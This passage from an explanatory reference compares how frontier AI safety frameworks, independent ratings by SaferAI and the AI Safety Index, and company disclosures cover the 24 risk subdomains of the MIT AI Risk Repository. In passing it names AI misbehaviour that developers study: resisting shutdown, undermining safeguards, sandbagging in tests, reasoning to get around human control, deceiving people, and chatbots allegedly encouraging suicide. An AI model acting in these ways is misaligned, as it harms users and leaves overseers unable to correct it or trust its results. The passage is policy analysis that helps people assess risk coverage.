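If the repository split subdomain 4.2 into cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives, and autonomous weapons, the list would grow from 24 subdomains to 29. OpenAI would get five ticks instead of three, and its score would rise from 12.5% to 17% with no change to its framework.

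Scoring by broad subdomains can also miss a change in coverage. OpenAI used to track nuclear and radiological capabilities, but in Version 2 it moved them to its Research Categories, which narrowed the range of weapons it regularly tests for. The score for subdomain 4.2 stays the same because covering either biological weapons or cyberattacks would be enough for a tick.

The match with 7.2 is also reasonable, although the study's explanation of it is too narrow. The repository's definition lists eight dangerous capabilities:

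- deception
- weapons development and acquisition
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- cyber-offence
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances)
- self-proliferation

Coggins and colleagues credit OpenAI only with testing for AI development. Its biological, chemical and cyber tests measure two more of the eight.

This makes the overlap with 4.2 hard to avoid. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts that used the same 24 subdomains, suggest a way to separate 4.2 from 7.2. They would place harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon in 4.2, and harm that could also come from an accident or a misaligned model (one that acts against people's intentions) in 7.2. They acknowledge that the two "overlap in practice".

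OpenAI can reasonably be given both ticks under this rule because it plans safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. However, the same cybersecurity test could justify either tick.

Governance failure (6.5) is the weakest of the three matches. The repository defines it as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. In its framework, OpenAI warns that AI research could speed up so much that "our current oversight practices are insufficient". The wording is similar, and although OpenAI is describing its own oversight, the repository's definition doesn't clearly exclude that.

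However, OpenAI's tests measure how well a model can do AI research, not whether anyone's oversight is working. The danger OpenAI describes in that passage includes people losing control of an AI system, which is closer to 7.1 than to weak regulation (6.5). If each Tracked Category had to go into a single subdomain, as each entry in the repository does, AI self-improvement would belong in 7.2, because that definition names AI development, and 6.5 would lose its tick.

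The match with competitive dynamics (6.4) is even harder to defend. It rests on a clause about what happens if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI says that it could then adjust its own safeguards, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
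- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Coggins and colleagues grade this as a request for "some research". The only research involved is confirming what the rival has done, and none of OpenAI's five Research Categories is about competition. They also read the clause as making OpenAI more willing to release dangerous models, and as support for the idea that developers will race to the bottom on safety. It seems odd to give OpenAI partial credit on 6.4 for a passage they regard as a sign of the problem. Even if OpenAI wrote the third condition specifically to prevent such a race, the clause still wouldn't be a research programme.

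The study gives no reasons for its grades on 7.1 and 7.3. The reasons for 7.1 are easy to find in OpenAI's Research Categories, which include resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (performing differently in tests than in real use).

OpenAI also does more on subdomain 7.1 than "some research" suggests, though its commitment is limited. If a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, the company requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards.

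The grade for 7.3 is harder to explain. This subdomain covers AI systems that fail because they are unreliable or not good enough at a task. Sandbagging might be the connection, since it also makes a model's performance inconsistent, but it looks like a different problem because a sandbagging model has the ability and hides it.

The study may understate OpenAI's coverage of subdomain 2.2 (AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks), which it grades as "allows evaluation". For any model that reaches High, OpenAI requires strict limits on who can access it, simulated attacks on the company's own systems and independent security audits. These measures protect the model and the systems around it from attackers, which is much of what 2.2 covers. The study leaves them out because it counts risks that OpenAI tests its models for, not safeguards.

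The two least convincing matches, 6.4 and 6.5, both involve conditions that make harm more likely, which are hard to test a model for. A framework is also a form of governance, so a generous scorer could count any framework as a response to 6.5, while a harsh one could count a weak framework as an example of the problem.

### The score under different rules

Coggins and colleagues report how many subdomains OpenAI prioritises, but no percentages. The scores below are this reference's own arithmetic, using their grades.

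| Rule | Categories that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation demanded | None | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Some evaluation requested | 4.2, 6.5, 7.2 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| The same, without the doubtful match for 6.5 | 4.2, 7.2 | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Some evaluation or research requested | 4.2, 6.4, 6.5, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Domains with some evaluation requested | 4, 6, 7 | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Five most severe risks, evaluation only | 4.2, 7.2 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
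| Five most severe risks, evaluation or research | 4.2, 6.4, 7.2 | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The last two rows use the five risks that experts considered most severe in a study by Saeri and colleagues: 7.2, 6.4, 4.2, 6.1 (power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits) and 3.1 (false or misleading information).

The highest scores are the most sensitive to scoring choices. OpenAI reaches 60% only if the clause about rivals counts as research on competitive dynamics; otherwise it scores 40%. Counting the overlapping subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 as one risk would lower that to 1 of 4, or 25%.

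The domain score has a similar weakness. A domain counts as covered if even one of its subdomains matches, so OpenAI gets credit for all socioeconomic and environmental harms because of the match for subdomain 6.5, although the study found no priority for evaluating job losses, inequality or environmental damage. Without that match, the score drops from 43% to 29%.

The score could also weight each subdomain by its number of entries. According to Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 7.3 contains about 9% of the repository's entries, while 7.5 (AI welfare and rights) contains less than 1%. The three subdomains with some evaluation contain about 13% of the entries, and the six with evaluation or research contain about 30%, close to the unweighted 12.5% and 25%. Weighting by entries therefore makes little difference to OpenAI's score, and the way the repository groups weapons and cyberattacks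 affects it more.

Five subdomains count as covered under some scoring rules but not others. For 6.4, 6.5, 7.1 and 7.3, the result depends on whether research is enough and how generously the scorer reads OpenAI's text. For security (2.2), it depends on whether required safeguards count as well as tests. If all five count, along with 4.2 and 7.2, OpenAI covers 7 of the 24 subdomains (29%).

The other 17 subdomains get no credit under any of these rules. They include every subdomain of discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction, as well as privacy, fraud, jobs and the environment. Two of the 17, power centralisation and false information, are among the five risks that experts rated most severe.

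Counting any mention as coverage would shorten this list. When OpenAI explains why it no longer tracks persuasion, it refers to influence operations, bias in its products and users' emotional well-being. Those remarks would add 4.1, 1.1 (unfair discrimination and misrepresentation) and 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use), raising the score to at least 10 of 24, or 42%. But OpenAI mentions these problems to say that it deals with them elsewhere, so there is little reason to count them as covered by the framework itself.

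## How do independent raters judge the range of risks a framework covers?

Two published ratings compare the frameworks of several companies. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, assessed twelve frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year, also grades companies on matters outside their frameworks.

SaferAI checks whether a framework covers four severe risks and gives partial credit, including for a good explanation of why a risk is missing. For the index, a panel of experts judges the range of risks covered. Neither rating counts how many of the repository's 24 subdomains a framework covers, and in both, breadth is only a small part of the final mark.

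### What SaferAI looks for

SaferAI's 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (mainly safeguards) and governance. Within risk identification, 40% of the score depends on how a framework deals with known risks, 20% on how it looks for unknown ones, and 40% on risk modelling, which means working out how each risk could lead to harm.

Half of the score for known risks comes from criterion 1.1.1, "Risks from literature and taxonomies are well covered", and half from criterion 1.1.2, "Exclusions are clearly justified and documented". Each criterion is worth 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5% of the overall score.

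Criterion 1.1.1 expects a framework to cover four risks:

- cyberattacks
- CBRN weapons
- manipulation or persuasion
- loss of control, which for SaferAI includes AI systems that do AI research on their own

The developer is also expected to divide loss of control into more specific dangers, such as deception or self-replication. It can earn further credit by citing the research it used to choose its risks.

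The criterion gives three examples of the literature it refers to: the 2022 classification by Weidinger and colleagues, a 2023 work by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the repository itself. The MIT team used the Weidinger classification as its starting point.

SaferAI lists far fewer risks than the repository, and its criterion includes no reason for choosing these four. They correspond roughly to subdomains 4.1 (disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale), 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm), 7.1 (AI pursuing its own goals) and 7.2 (AI possessing dangerous capabilities). A framework could cover every risk SaferAI expects and still cover only 4 of the repository's 24 subdomains, or 17%.

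Criterion 1.1.2 applies to the same four risks, so developers don't have to explain why they leave out privacy or job losses. A developer can meet the criterion by covering all four risks and breaking loss of control into parts, or by giving strong reasons for whatever it leaves out. Those reasons must rest on scientific literature or consensus, the developer's own published threat modelling, or a review by named outside experts.

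For both criteria, the possible marks are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A framework gets 10% if it barely acknowledges the point, 25% if it covers part of the point in little detail, and 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. One researcher proposed the marks for risk identification, and two others checked them for consistency between companies.

### How the twelve companies scored

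| Company | Coverage (1.1.1) | Reasons for exclusions (1.1.2) | Known risks (average of the two) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 63% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 13% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 25% | 16% |
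| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 18% | 16% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 25% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 13% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

These scores come from the detailed results in Stelling and colleagues' paper. Its discussion section gives OpenAI 63% and Google DeepMind 43% for criterion 1.1.1, but those figures are each company's average for the two criteria.

The median company scored 25% for coverage and 10% for the reasons it gave. Most frameworks monitor between two and four kinds of risk, so the low marks partly reflect a lack of detail and explanation. Anthropic's marks are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the paper discloses.

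Google DeepMind and OpenAI both get 75% for different coverage. Google DeepMind is the only one of the twelve companies that covers all four expected risks. OpenAI's framework no longer tracks persuasion, but it gets the same mark because it divides loss of control into several dangers, including self-replication and sandbagging. The paper calls these "tracked subcategories", although OpenAI lists them as Research Categories. A risk can therefore count towards SaferAI's coverage mark even if the developer has only promised to study it.

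A framework's overall score is a poor indicator of the range of risks it covers. Google DeepMind scores 43% on known risks and Meta scores 18%, but Google DeepMind is one point behind Meta overall. Magic scores twice as high as Microsoft for coverage but much lower overall.

SaferAI also calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. For known risks alone, it would score 63%, the same as OpenAI, because no other company beat OpenAI on either criterion.

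This calculation takes the highest mark on each criterion and doesn't pool the risks that different companies cover. A framework that combined Google DeepMind's manipulation category with OpenAI's more detailed treatment of loss of control would be broader than either company's framework, and might score above 75% for coverage.

### How Meta got 18%

Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. SaferAI expects a framework to cover four risks, and Meta's covers one of them and part of another, since it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. SaferAI gave Meta 25% on criterion 1.1.1 for this coverage.

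Meta publishes a test for choosing risks, with four conditions that closely resemble OpenAI's. But it doesn't explain how the risks it leaves out fail this test, so readers can't tell whether Meta considered and rejected manipulation or never considered it. SaferAI gave Meta 10% on criterion 1.1.2.

The average of 25% and 10% is 17.5%, which the paper rounds to 18%. Meta also got 0% for looking for unknown risks and 41% for risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve. Its score for risk identification is therefore:

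(0.40 × 17.5%) + (0.20 × 0%) + (0.40 × 41%) = 23.4%

About 70% of that score comes from how carefully Meta analyses the few risks it covers. Full marks on both criteria for known risks would raise Meta's overall score from 21% to only about 29%.

### When a good reason counts as coverage

Under SaferAI's rules, a framework can meet the coverage requirement in criterion 1.1.1 without covering all four risks if it scores above 50% on the other criterion, which rates its reasons.

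Suppose a developer covers every risk on the list except manipulation. It publishes a study by named experts who conclude that its models are no more persuasive than existing tools, and it says what evidence would change its mind. That developer could score highly on both criteria. In a count of subdomains, it would get no credit for manipulation, the same as a developer that had never considered the risk.

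No company has benefited from this rule so far, because the highest mark for reasons is OpenAI's 50%. Like Meta, OpenAI doesn't show how the risks it excludes fail its conditions. OpenAI's mark may be higher than Meta's because it lists Research Categories, and criterion 1.1.2 gives extra credit for naming risks that a developer might monitor later.

Giving a reason for excluding a risk isn't enough to earn a high score. Cohere explicitly rejects nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on them is too immature and often lacks clear accounts of how the harm would happen. SaferAI gave the company 10%, partly because Cohere doesn't say what would change its decision. That matters if a risk is left out because the research is immature.

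Anthropic scored 25%. Its policy at the time left out persuasion because, after consulting experts, the company had concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include, according to an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. SaferAI's main criticism was that Anthropic was particularly weak at explaining why it gave cyberattacks lower priority than other risks.

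This rule separates considered decisions from oversights and gives developers a reason to publish their thinking. But it requires raters to judge the argument as well as the text. A rater can check in a few minutes whether a framework mentions manipulation, but needs expertise in manipulation to decide whether a company has good grounds for ignoring it. Companies also have an interest in finding reasons to do less, so SaferAI's demand for outside evidence is important.

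SaferAI's marks don't always seem to match the wording of its criteria. Google DeepMind covers all four risks and identifies instrumental reasoning (a model working out how to get around human control) as a specific form of loss of control. That appears to satisfy the first way of meeting criterion 1.1.2, yet the company got 10%. Perhaps the raters thought that naming one specific danger didn't break the risks down enough. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about individual marks.

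### Credit for looking beyond the list

SaferAI gives another 5% of the overall score for a commitment to look for risks that nobody has listed. A framework can earn it by describing open-ended testing before release, in which a team with enough time, expertise and access to the model looks for unexpected risks.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0%, and none scored more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework did more by setting up a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk and describing its existing list as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

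A count of subdomains has no equivalent, so a developer that found and tested for a completely new danger would gain nothing.

### How the AI Safety Index judges breadth

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk identification is one of the four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. It covers how thoroughly a company has dealt with "known risks in the literature", whether it looks for new ones, and how it models them.

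The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, but did not use SaferAI's scores. A panel of seven outside experts reads a summary of each framework. Those assigned to the domain decide how much weight to give each indicator, and each expert gives each company a single letter grade. The institute averages these grades, then averages the results across all six domains to get each company's overall grade.

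The index therefore has no separate grade for the range of risks a framework covers. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, risk identification would make up a quarter of one domain, or about 4% of the overall grade, and the range of known risks would be part of that.

The reviewers see each framework alongside the relevant part of the European Union's code of practice. The code names four risks that companies must always consider, essentially the same four as SaferAI's: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The institute provides them as background and tells reviewers to use their own judgement.

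The range of risks a developer appears to cover can depend heavily on which document is rated. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four risks in the code. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers two of them, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and also sets a threshold for automated research. Reviewers saw both documents in the same column and gave Anthropic a single B−, the highest grade in this domain. OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

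The index also grades four companies that have no framework: Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

In the index's July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave five companies percentage scores on two criteria that match SaferAI's almost word for word and have the same weights. OpenAI got 50% for coverage and 10% for its reasons, an average of 30%. SaferAI's later assessment of the twelve frameworks gave OpenAI 63%.

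If both scores refer to the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, its rating more than doubled without any change to the text. Google DeepMind's average also rose, from 18% to 43%, but the company had published a new version of its framework in September that covered manipulation.

### What the index says about the scope of testing

The clearest criticism of narrowness in the Summer 2026 edition appears in a different domain, risk assessment, which covers the tests companies run. One reviewer objected to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", found no discussion of how companies chose which risks to assess, and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

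The reference to death may concern cases, discussed elsewhere in the index, in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves. A company could test carefully for every risk on SaferAI's list and still miss this one, because it involves no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control.

It is hard to tell how much this criticism affected the grades, because it came from one reviewer and the index doesn't publish individual grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, and two reviewers said OpenAI had the broadest coverage. The report also noted that Meta ran no tests for manipulation and that xAI had no data on automated AI research.

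The index covers some other harms in a separate Current Harms domain, which includes user privacy, watermarks for AI-generated content, military use and serious incidents. A company that handles privacy badly can lose marks there, whether or not its framework mentions privacy. The institute admits that this domain still omits much, including environmental harm and the concentration of power.

### The same framework under each approach

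Coggins and colleagues did not score Meta, but applying their method to its 2025 framework gives a rough comparison. The framework would get a tick for 4.2 because it covers cyberattacks and weapons, and for 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation) because one of the outcomes Meta aims to prevent is widespread economic damage from scams. A tick for 7.2 is also reasonable because that subdomain includes weapons development and cyber-offence, although Coggins and colleagues gave OpenAI this tick only for testing AI self-improvement.

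| Approach | What raters look for | Partial credit? | Credit for a reasoned exclusion? | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomain count (tests only) | 24 subdomains | No | No | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| SaferAI, coverage only | Four severe risks | Yes | Yes, if the reasons score above 50% | 25% | 75% |
| SaferAI, known risks | Four severe risks and reasons for any gaps | Yes | Yes | 18% | 63% |
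| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | Main risks in the literature and reasons for any gaps | Yes | Yes | 13% | 30% |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | No fixed list | Yes, through letter grades | Left to reviewers | C− | C+ |

The last row shows the grade for each framework as a whole, and Meta's grade takes its April 2026 version into account. That version adds loss of control as a main category and lists nuclear and radiological weapons as an area for further work. Counting it would probably give Meta a fourth tick, for subdomain 7.1, and raise its total to 17%.

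Meta and OpenAI tie on the subdomain count, but SaferAI gives OpenAI more than three times Meta's score for known risks. Part of the difference comes from what each measure counts. Meta's subdomain count includes fraud, which SaferAI doesn't expect a framework to cover. SaferAI also gives OpenAI credit for its research on loss of control, which the subdomain count excludes because it includes only planned tests. The rest of the difference comes from SaferAI's judgement of how well each company explains its choices.

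A developer that addresses only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons covers half of SaferAI's list but only one of the repository's subdomains, or about 4% of them.

Opposite choices can score well on different lists. Cohere has SaferAI's lowest coverage mark, but it is one of only two companies whose frameworks name unlawful discrimination. On the repository's list, it could therefore get a tick for 1.1 (unfair discrimination and misrepresentation), which OpenAI and Meta do not get.

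A percentage from SaferAI is difficult to interpret without the notes behind it because it combines how many risks a framework covers, how finely it divides them and how well it explains the gaps. SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind every score. A subdomain count is cruder, but anyone can see which subdomains were marked as covered and dispute them one at a time.

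### Which raters use the MIT list

Of the three studies, only the one by Coggins and colleagues uses the repository directly, by matching one framework to all 24 subdomains.

Stelling and colleagues take their criteria mainly from a risk management proposal that SaferAI researchers and others published in 2025. They name the repository as an example of the literature a framework should reflect, but they don't use its categories, count its subdomains or expect developers to cover most of them.

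The AI Safety Index's only documented link to the repository is indirect, through SaferAI's criterion. The index's description of its methods credits SaferAI for the framework indicators and does not mention the MIT list. Its six domains mostly group company practices, such as whistleblower protection and information sharing, whereas the repository's seven domains group risks.

Under SaferAI's rules, a developer could raise its score by citing the repository as a source for its choice of risks, even if it covered only a few of the 24 subdomains.

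## Which of the 24 risks do developers acknowledge in their other public documents?

Large AI developers mostly acknowledge everyday harms in their annual reports, policies and web pages. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents of 13 large listed companies that build general-purpose AI models against all 24 subdomains. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

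Frontier safety frameworks show roughly the opposite pattern, so a developer's coverage score depends heavily on which of its documents a researcher reads.

### How the study worked

*Unmitigated?* is the repository team's study of what companies disclose. The team took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Most of the 200, including banks, drug makers and oil producers, only use AI or build specialised systems.

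For each company, the team searched the official website, retrieved the latest annual report and used AI agents to look for documents elsewhere. A language model first assessed the relevance of 13,999 search results, and a person made each final decision. This left 539 documents, of which 41% were annual reports. The rest included sustainability reports, AI principles and company policies.

The team then searched the documents for 165 terms, from "AI" to "reward hacking", and extracted 7,085 passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled each passage with any of the 24 risks acknowledged in it. For each company and risk, a human reviewer looked at the labelled passages and decided whether the company had acknowledged the risk.

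The team tested the labels on 500 passages. The model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but when two people chose risks for the same passage, their choices overlapped by only 48% to 64% on average. This suggests that people find the 24 subdomains hard to tell apart.

In June 2026, the team emailed 178 of the companies and invited them to correct errors or add missing documents. Sixteen replied.

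### What counts as an acknowledgement

An acknowledgement is a public statement in which a company recognises that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it describes a response. One such statement is enough for a tick. The statement must be about AI, so a general remark about "privacy concerns" doesn't count. A shareholder's proposal that the company reprints doesn't count either. This standard is close to the "any mention" rule, the most generous of the three in the invented example at the start of this reference.

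In a passage the team gives as an example, Intel wrote that language models may amplify biases in their training data, which the team counted towards 1.1 (unfair discrimination and misrepresentation). Intel also wrote that people can manipulate the models to spread misinformation and phishing emails, which counted towards 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation). The passage named privacy and explainability as factors to consider, but the team did not count either.

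A company needs to write very little for the team to count it towards a risk. For example, GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, requires suppliers to keep a list of trusted data sources to protect against "data poisoning" (tampering with the data that an AI system learns from). The team counted this towards 2.2 (AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks).

Two companies can also get a tick for the same risk by making very different statements. PepsiCo's annual report warns that attackers could use AI to create malware, which would increase its own cybersecurity risks. Google's framework describes the possibility that one of Google's own models could fully automate some cyberattacks. Both statements count towards 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm).

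The label for 6.3 (economic and cultural devaluation of human effort) is similarly broad. Four of the five published examples are mainly about intellectual property, which few readers would guess from the name. In one of the four, Qualcomm warns that it could lose some of its own rights by using AI.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. For this estimate, the team counted each of the 100 largest companies once and each of the 100 randomly drawn companies nine times, because each drawn company represents nine companies of similar rank.

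The average company in the top 100 acknowledged 2.9 of the 24 risks, or 12%. Five risks made up 53% of all acknowledgements:

- discrimination (41 companies)
- weapons and cyberattacks (35)
- fraud and scams (29)
- loss of privacy (26)
- devaluation of human creativity (25)

None of the 200 companies acknowledged 6.1 (power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits), 3.2 (pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality) or 7.5 (AI welfare and rights). Only Wolters Kluwer, an information company, acknowledged 6.4 (competitive dynamics), warning that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. Four companies, all general-purpose developers, acknowledged 7.2 (AI possessing dangerous capabilities).

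The 272 experts in the team's companion survey rated power centralisation, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks. Across all 24 risks, the team found no clear relationship between how severe experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it.

Other researchers get different totals because they count different things. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 72% of S&P 500 companies called AI a material risk. The most common concern was damage to the company's reputation, which is not one of the repository's 24 subdomains.

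### The 13 general-purpose developers

The team classified 13 of the top 100 as developers of general-purpose AI: Alibaba, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, AMD, Apple, China Mobile, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Salesforce, Samsung and Tencent. Only Alibaba, Alphabet and Meta had developing such models as their main AI role. NVIDIA, for instance, is included because it builds models as well as chips.

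| Subdomain | General-purpose developers | All of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11 of 13 (85%) | 41% |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 9 of 13 (69%) | 26% |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 9 of 13 (69%) | 15% |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 9 of 13 (69%) | 25% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 8 of 13 (62%) | 35% |
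| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 7 of 13 (54%) | 9% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 7 of 13 (54%) | 16% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 6 of 13 (46%) | 16% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6 of 13 (46%) | 12% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 6 of 13 (46%) | 29% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 6 of 13 (46%) | 18% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4 of 13 (31%) | 4% |
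| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 3 of 13 (23%) | 6% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 3 of 13 (23%) | 7% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3 of 13 (23%) | 19% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 2 of 13 (15%) | 4% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 2 of 13 (15%) | 4% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2% |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 1 of 13 (8%) | 3% |
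| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 1 of 13 (8%) | 1% |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 0 of 13 | 0% |
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 0 of 13 | 0% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 0 of 13 | 0% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 0 of 13 | 0% |

These 13 companies acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks, a coverage score of 34%. That is far higher than the score for the top 100 as a whole, but the 13 varied widely. Because the group is so small, one company can change any rate in the table by almost 8 percentage points.

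The wider sample adds only two more general-purpose developers, Baidu and China Telecom. Each counts nine times, so together they make up 18 of the estimated 31 such developers in the top 1,000. This makes the estimates too uncertain to be useful. For misalignment, the confidence interval runs from 6.5% to 93.5%.

Alphabet and IBM were the two companies that acknowledged misalignment. The published example from Alphabet is one line in the first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, which says that protection against AI systems "acting adversarially against humans" may require additions to the framework. IBM's guide to responsible use is more detailed and lists several ways an AI agent's actions could be misaligned. Some, such as deceiving people to achieve a goal, fit risk 7.1 well, but others, such as people using an agent for something it wasn't built for, seem closer to ordinary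 misuse.

In the expert survey, general-purpose developers' responsibility for addressing risks was rated highest for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, at 4.9 out of 5, and was 4.6 for discrimination. The experts gave these developers at least 4.0 for every risk they rated, so the low rate for misalignment does not simply reflect developers prioritizing risks that others are responsible for. Developers left out many risks that the experts think they are responsible for addressing.

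### Why safety frameworks show a different pattern

Much of the difference comes from what each document is for. A company writes its annual report for investors, who want to know what could cost it money, such as a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool or a copyright claim. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) studied the annual filings of US companies and found mainly legal and competitive concerns. A framework is about severe harm to the public, and OpenAI's criteria, for example, exclude most of the harms at the top of the table.

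The risks a company acknowledges vary greatly with the type of document. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), a study of 50 large companies by a nonprofit, found that companies often describe risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual filings and describe policies and governance in sustainability reports. In the full results, the disclosure rate for the risk of breaking laws and regulations was 82% in financial reports, 8% in sustainability reports and 0% in reports about AI.

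Risk 4.2 is a partial exception to the contrast with frameworks. It ranks high in both kinds of document, though often for different reasons, as PepsiCo and Google illustrate. The published figures probably understate how much annual reports and policies differ from frameworks, because the MIT team's collection included some frameworks. Both published examples for dangerous capabilities come from frameworks, one by Google and one by Amazon. If Alphabet mentioned misalignment only in Google's framework, leaving that framework out would have cut the rate for that risk from 15% to 8%.

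Microsoft shows what a researcher could miss by reading only one type of document. The team's published examples alone give Microsoft ticks for eight subdomains, drawn from six documents:

- toxic content (1.2)
- unequal performance (1.3)
- privacy (2.1)
- security (2.2)
- cyberattacks and weapons (4.2)
- overreliance (5.1)
- governance failure (6.5)
- unreliable systems (7.3)

Only one of these eight risks, 4.2, is a standard topic for frontier safety frameworks, so a researcher who scored Microsoft based on a typical framework would miss the other seven.

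IBM has no framework to score, but it is one of the two companies here that acknowledged misalignment and the only one of all 200 that acknowledged multi-agent risks.

Scoring a company on all its documents together would be fairer, but under the acknowledgement rule a sentence in an annual report would count as much as a detailed commitment in a framework, even though such a sentence usually commits the company to nothing. A researcher could avoid this by publishing two scores, one for the risks a company acknowledges anywhere and one for those it has promised to act on.

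### What the figures leave out

The biggest gap is in the sample, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock exchange. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared, only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the 200. The 85% and 15% therefore apply to large listed technology companies and may not hold for the developers of the most capable models.

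The team also excluded system cards and other documents about individual models, because it wanted to study how companies are governed. Developers report tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour in those documents, so the 15% probably understates how much they publish on the subject. The exclusion wasn't entirely consistent, since two of the Microsoft examples come from notes about its Copilot products.

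The documents also go out of date quickly. The team finished its main search in February 2026, two months before Meta added loss of control to the risks in its framework. If that counts as acknowledging misalignment, 3 of the 13 developers (23%) now do so.

Here too, a company may be acting on a risk it doesn't acknowledge. The team found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the risks, so at least three described a safeguard without acknowledging any risk on the list. Some companies may also keep quiet for competitive reasons.

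The results of *Unmitigated?* show only which risks companies acknowledge, not how they respond to them, although its subtitle refers to companies "responding" to AI risks. Saeri and colleagues had hoped to match each safeguard to the risk it addresses, but gave up because companies described their safeguards too vaguely. They now recommend that reporting rules require companies to state which risk each safeguard addresses.

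Evidence from the UK suggests that companies often mention AI risks without disclosing anything substantive about them. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained a disclosure classified as substantive. A score based on acknowledgement would count any mention the same as a substantive disclosure.

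Some of the MIT group's funders are among the companies it studied. The paper discloses this without naming them and states that none influenced the work. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded this study and reviewed its design, is not in the sample. The team has published its data and code, so outsiders can check the results for individual companies.

### Has the team extended the review to frontier developers?

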